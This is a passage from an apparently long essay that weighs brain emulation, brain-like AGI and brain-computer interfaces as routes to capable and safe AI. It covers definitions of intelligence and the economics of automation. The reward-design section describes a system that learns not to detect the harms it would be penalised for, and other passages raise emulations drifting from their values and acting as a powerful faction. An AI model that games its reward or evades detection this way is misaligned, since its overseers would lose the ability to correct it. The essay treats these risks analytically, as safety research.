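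Robots learn slowly and break things, so researchers often train them in simulation first. They also can't yet feel or smell much of what people can. These limits are good reasons to want better sensors, but they don't make brain recordings a substitute.

### What would show that brain data adds something

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests that researchers approach such disputes by comparing a grounded model with an ungrounded one and looking for measurable differences. If they find none, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question at hand.

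For brain data, researchers could start with several copies of the same text-trained model and spend the same amount of money on further training for each:

- more text;
- video, sound and touch recorded by people going about their day;
- practice with a robot or in a simulated world;
- the same video, sound and touch, with recordings of those people's brain activity;
- the same again, with the brain recordings shuffled as a control.

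A sixth copy should train on a sample of human ratings, since this inexpensive method has already improved models' judgements about the senses. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) also recommends testing hearing and smell separately, because some senses may add much more to concepts than others.

The tests should include words and situations that appeared in none of the models' training data. Ratings would be a start, but practical tasks would be more convincing, such as judging from a photograph whether a chain is under load, using an unfamiliar tool, or noticing that a patient's description of pain doesn't fit the diagnosis. The model trained on real brain recordings would have to beat both the version trained on shuffled recordings and the models trained with cameras and robots. If it did better only on words for pain, hunger and fear, that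 would support recording the brain for those experiences and using cheaper sensors for the rest.

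## Whether human-like intelligence is the right target

Even a perfect copy of a brain would have only a human kind of intelligence, and engineers may be able to build something better. Critics of the brain route often compare it to early attempts at flight. For centuries inventors tried and failed to fly with flapping wings. Aeroplanes have fixed wings and a separate engine, and they fly faster and carry more than any bird. These critics argue that AI researchers should work out the principles of intelligence, as aircraft designers worked out aerodynamics, instead of copying the brain's biological details.

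The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that studying birds was a waste of time. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, and the Wright brothers steered by twisting their aircraft's wings, an idea they took partly from watching birds. Birds can also do things that airliners can't, such as land on a branch. It is easy to tell whether a machine is flying, but people disagree about what an intelligent machine has to do, so it is harder to know which parts of a brain it could do without, as aircraft do without feathers.

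### A definition that leaves people out

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without mentioning people. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, which makes little sense for machines that may be thousands of times better or worse than one another. Their informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.

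They illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. If each coin landed heads 90% of the time, two heads would come up 81% of the time, and an intelligent player would soon notice and switch to guessing two.

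The formal version adds up an agent's performance across all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth.

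AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run, has the highest possible score. A perfect copy of a human brain would score lower, so human intelligence is not the maximum under this definition.

But nobody can use the formula to compare real systems. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing them directly. The weights are also a poor guide to usefulness. An office, with its staff, files and customs, would take an enormously long program to describe, so skill at office work would hardly affect an agent's score.

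### How general people are

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Evolution made humans good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and recognising things. Even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best chess player who ever lived, can be beaten by a program that isn't hard to write. The group, which includes the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, would rather aim for AI that can learn to beat people at anything important and do useful things that people can't.

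Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reply that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of any of these, so people can master only a tiny fraction of possible tasks.

Both sides are partly right, but their dispute matters less for AGI than it seems, because AI that could do most of people's cognitive work would transform the economy whether or not anyone called it general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that even "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. That is a problem for a mathematical theory, but an employer can still compare a system with the people who do a job now.

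Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem covers all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, while real problems share a lot of structure. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude, a general-purpose model, to find the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier.

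### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) raises a different objection in *The Turing Trap*, that building machines to imitate people is bad for people. He distinguishes *automation*, in which machines do what people already do, from *augmentation*, in which machines help people do new things. When machines can replace workers, the workers lose bargaining power and may lose political influence too. The trap is that they then have no way to improve their position. He thinks engineers, managers and governments have too much incentive to automate.

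He also thinks imitation is unambitious. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had free pottery, shepherding and bloodletting, but still no antibiotics or telephones. Most of the value economies have created since then has come from new goods and services.

An emulation would be an extreme case of the AI that Brynjolfsson fears, which replaces workers instead of augmenting them. Reading mammograms is only one of the 27 tasks he counts in a radiologist's job, which also includes comforting worried patients. An emulated radiologist with a suitable body could in principle do all 27. Implants that link people to AI are closer to augmentation, at least for the people who have them.

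But this is a weak argument for conventional AI, which can also replace workers and will probably do so sooner. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) adds that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and poorly tested. For example, a program that lets one lawyer do the work of three augments that lawyer and replaces two colleagues.

### Minds that can pool what they learn

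Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, argues that digital minds have an advantage because they can pool what they learn in a way brains never can. Thousands of copies of one model can each study different material. Because the copies have the same connections, engineers can combine the changes to those connections and give every copy what all the others learned. People have to explain things to one another in words because no two brains have the same wiring.

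The difference in speed is huge. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. A person speaking at 13 bits a second, the rate estimated earlier, would take about 39,000 years to convey them. This exaggerates the gap because most of those bits aren't separate pieces of knowledge, but conveying even one bit in a thousand would take about 39 years.

Emulations would have part of this advantage. Salamon points out in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that a digital mind can be copied as quickly as any other software. One emulated engineer could become a thousand, but combining what the thousand then learned would be much harder. Brains grow and remove synapses as they learn, so the copies' wiring would soon differ. Nobody knows whether merging two sets of memories would produce someone who remembered both lives or someone badly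 confused.

### What brains still do better

Brynjolfsson accepts that specialised machines tend to fail in unexpected situations, where human-like intelligence is at its best. Legg and Hutter give the example of Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him at chess in 1997. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

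Later programs such as AlphaZero can learn a new set of rules without help, but they practise on millions of games, while Kasparov would need only a short explanation. Children likewise learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that GPT-3 needed. People are also more reliable than the best models of 2026 at simple visual tasks, such as counting mugs.

Byrnes thinks the largest gap is in long projects. His example in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* is founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. Some people can do this, and he thinks language models are far from being able to. METR's figures support him for now. Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, or 370 times the 27-hour horizon of the best public models. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 10,000 hours in about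 two and a half years, but that trend covers tasks with checkable answers, and most of the work of running a company is not of that kind.

Byrnes also doubts that language models can work things out far beyond what people already know, as human societies did when they invented language and science. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude makes Byrnes's view much harder to believe, although Alpöge guided the early stages.

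Learning quickly from little data is therefore the most valuable ability that AI could still take from the brain. Engineers who understood how the brain learns could use its methods without copying any particular person's brain. Human habits might even limit an AI's performance. Brynjolfsson quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who is convinced that one superhuman game-playing program was so strong because it had not learned from people.

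### An emulation as a source of human values

Safety is a separate reason to want human-like intelligence. A very capable AI that disregarded human welfare could do enormous harm, and nobody has a reliable way to give an AI the goals its makers intend. An emulation of a decent person would start with that person's values, so nobody would have to write them down.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that a faster copy of a person could plausibly stay loyal to the slower original, and treats this as an existence proof, a single case showing that something is possible. The writer expects to feel that loyalty whether as the copy or the original, partly out of sentiment. The proof covers only one copy's loyalty to one person. Strangers would have less reason to trust the copy, and the essay rejects the idea of shared "human values" altogether.

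Mineault and colleagues base a broader argument on people's long experience with human minds. Societies have laws and customs that encourage cooperation and discourage harm. Mineault and colleagues hope that understanding how the brain makes this possible will help engineers build similar constraints into AI.

Other supporters base their case on what emulations could do. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* stresses that digital people could be copied easily and run much faster than living ones. Supporters conclude that developers could cheaply ask a trusted digital person to check an AI's decisions. They add that digital people would narrow the gap in power between humanity and AI, give companies less reason to build other kinds of AI, and give governments practice in policing large computers.

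Based on the earlier cost estimates, checking decisions this way would cost 40 to 200 times as much as asking a living professional. Companies would still want conventional AI, which is cheaper than either.

Speed would help less than early supporters hoped. Salamon imagines a project that achieves emulation four years before its rivals and runs its emulations 1,000 times faster than people, which would give its researchers 4,000 years of thinking time to work on safety. At five times human speed, which seems a more realistic limit for early hardware, they would have 20 years. That would still be valuable, but experiments on real equipment would not go any faster.

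The strategy also requires emulation to come before other powerful AI, which is unlikely unless governments halt AI development. Suppose they did, and that emulations would then take T = 12 months to build. If the halt has a small, constant chance h of collapsing each month, finishing Δ months sooner matters only if the collapse would have come in those last Δ months. The probability of that is roughly

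h × Δ × e^(−hT)

which is highest when h = 1/12. One rough guess is that $100 million spent on emulation now would save 0.3 months later. The probability is then 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%, and any other value of h makes it lower. So even in a world where emulations are badly needed, early spending probably wouldn't decide whether they arrived in time.

### How a trustworthy person could change

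Mineault and colleagues warn that humans are not reliably safe, because people wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. A naive copy of the brain would reproduce these flaws, and even choosing an admirable person such as Gandhi would raise hard questions about whose values to copy. They suggest copying only selected strengths, such as robust perception and the ability to understand and cooperate with others.

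Copying only the good parts of a person is sensible, but researchers would first have to find those parts. This gives up the main attraction of emulation, which was that nobody would need to know what makes a person good.

Even if the person copied is good, the emulation might have a different character. Slight errors in its learning rules could act like a drug taken every day. Small chemical differences do affect how people think. For example, changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT has a measurable effect on cognitive style. The most dangerous errors would leave the emulation competent. Testers would notice at once if it couldn't speak, but they might miss a slight loss of pity, especially if it took months to appear.

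A perfect copy of a person would still be in a situation no human has faced. A thousand copies of one person would share the same blind spots and could act as a single faction. If they ran at five times normal speed, an hour's conversation with a living friend would feel to them like five hours. They would also have far more power than the original had, and history gives little reason to expect people with that much power to treat everyone else well. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that an emulation will drift away from its original unless it keeps studying what that person wants.

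Developers could limit drift by restarting the emulation from a saved copy, but then it would forget whatever it had learned since, and repeated resets could wrong a being that may be conscious.

To keep up with advanced AI, an emulation would need to become much more intelligent, which would alter its mind far more than a small copying error would. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Engineers might find it easier to predict the effects of changing an AI they had designed themselves.

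The safest emulations would therefore be accurate, unenhanced copies of a carefully chosen person, run in small numbers for short periods. They might be about as trustworthy as the original person, but at that scale they would add little to what that person could do alone.

### The brain's learning method without human drives

Brain-like AGI would not start with anyone's values, because its builders would copy only the brain's learning methods. Byrnes describes the brain as learning to get more of a signal called reward. Innate drives determine this signal, making pain bad and eating when hungry good. He argues that these drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that even compassion and the wish for justice ultimately depend on them. Programmers who copied the learning methods would have to define the reward themselves, and could choose any reward they liked.

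Suppose a system is choosing between a plan that earns $100 but injures a stranger and a plan that earns $90 and injures nobody. If its reward is one point per dollar earned, it will choose the first. If it also loses 20 points for each injury, the first plan scores only 80, so it will choose the second. Its knowledge and learning method are the same in both cases. The penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the system loses points only for injuries it detects, and a clever system might learn not to detect them.

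Byrnes points out that if MuZero, a game-playing program, always received zero reward, it would act at random forever and never start to care about justice. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and social behaviour. This is good evidence that some social drives have their own circuits, but weaker evidence about a sense of justice, because researchers can't study that in mice.

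Some psychologists, including Steven Pinker, reject Byrnes's view that the cortex learns almost everything from scratch. If they are right, a copy of the cortex's design might include some built-in social abilities. But it is possible to understand people without caring about them, as con artists do.

Byrnes thinks language models follow instructions fairly sensibly mainly because they learned by imitating people. A conventional model trained on human writing might therefore behave more humanely than an AGI that learned exactly as a brain does. This advantage may shrink as developers rely more on training that rewards results.

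A complete emulation of a person should preserve their drives, provided it includes the hypothalamus, the brainstem and the bodily signals they respond to. But the best maps of human and mouse brain tissue are of the cortex. A team that modelled the cortex well and guessed at the rest could produce a system that learns quickly but has distorted motives.

### Reading values from the brain

Data from brain implants and scanners might help AI learn what people value. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* describes several proposals, most from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. One is to train a model to reproduce a person's brain signals along with their words, in the hope that it will reach its answers in a human way. Another is to use brain data to narrow down which values could explain a person's behaviour.

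The most practical proposal is to use BCIs to collect more detailed feedback for training AI. Developers often train AI on people's ratings of its answers, but a yes or no gives at most one bit of information. A person may find an answer helpful, funny and slightly disturbing all at once. A reader of the post suggests that a BCI might pick up about 15 such reactions, which at ten levels each would give up to 50 bits per answer. Few people could report that many feelings accurately.

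Collecting those bits would be difficult. Some of the regions involved, such as the amygdala, lie deep in the brain, where EEG picks up very little. Researchers would also have to learn which signal means "disturbing" by asking people when they feel disturbed, so the method would still depend on what people say. It would be cheaper to start with more detailed questionnaires, facial expressions and heart rate. The post reports no experiments, and the attempt mentioned earlier to tune language models on scans of people making moral decisions produced no benefit.

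Better brain recordings might still not settle what a person values. A smoker may say they want to quit and yet keep smoking. A recording might show the craving clearly, but not whether an AI should act on the craving or on the wish to quit. Brain data would be more useful where people misjudge their own reactions, such as when a reviewer approves an answer without noticing that it made them uneasy.

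*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes the more ambitious plan of training a network to predict one person's actions from recordings of their brain. With up-to-date recordings, the network could just detect decisions the person had already made. Engineers would supply older and older recordings as training went on, so that the network had to learn how the person decides. They would start with an untrained network, so that the result would be unlikely to be much smarter than the person. Neuralink's current implants are badly placed for this because they record from the motor cortex, which a decision usually reaches only after the person has made it.

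In a 2016 interview, Musk said that merging with AI through implants would solve the problem of controlling it, because "we are the AI collectively". But an implant that sends instructions faster doesn't make an AI more likely to follow them. If the AI did most of the thinking, the person might have little control over the result.

### Whether emulation research does more harm than good

Some opponents of emulation research accept that a finished emulation could make the world safer. They object because AI companies could use partial results to build powerful systems without human values before the emulation is finished. They think the research does harm until it is nearly complete, and that most projects would never get that far.

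A secret project's partial results would be hard to keep secret in practice, because the project would need many specialists for many years, and some of them would leave and take what they knew with them. There are also buyers for the results, such as Flourish, a company with a reported $500 million in funding that employs neuroscientists who hope to discover the brain's core algorithm.

The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that brain research speeds up AI. AI researchers have used little from neuroscience in recent years, and one rough estimate is that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. Opponents reply that neuroscientists haven't yet discovered much that AI companies could use, but that a project getting close to emulation would.

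Byrnes agrees with much of this. If someone told him only that they planned to work on emulation, he would guess the work was harmful. But he thinks each project should be judged on what it would reveal. A company can build AGI without knowing how human drives work, so research on those drives does little to speed up AGI development. The same research might be essential for making AGI safe, and it won't happen unless somebody sets out to do it, so he supports mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem.

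Byrnes's critics answer that AI safety researchers have often accepted a little extra risk in return for a promised safety benefit, usually with bad results, and that funders can't tell in advance which promises are sound. They also suspect that research harmless enough to publish will miss the hardest parts of the problem. Byrnes replies that people should require a large benefit before doing work that speeds up AI, but shouldn't rule it out entirely, because nobody can stop basic AI research everywhere forever.

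How much this matters depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives within a few years, partial brain models will come too late to speed it up much, and a human connectome in 2040 won't help make it safe. If conventional AI stalls for decades, both the danger and the benefit grow much larger, because the brain's learning methods might end the stall. Funders who want to prepare for that case should pay for research on human drives before research on how the cortex learns.
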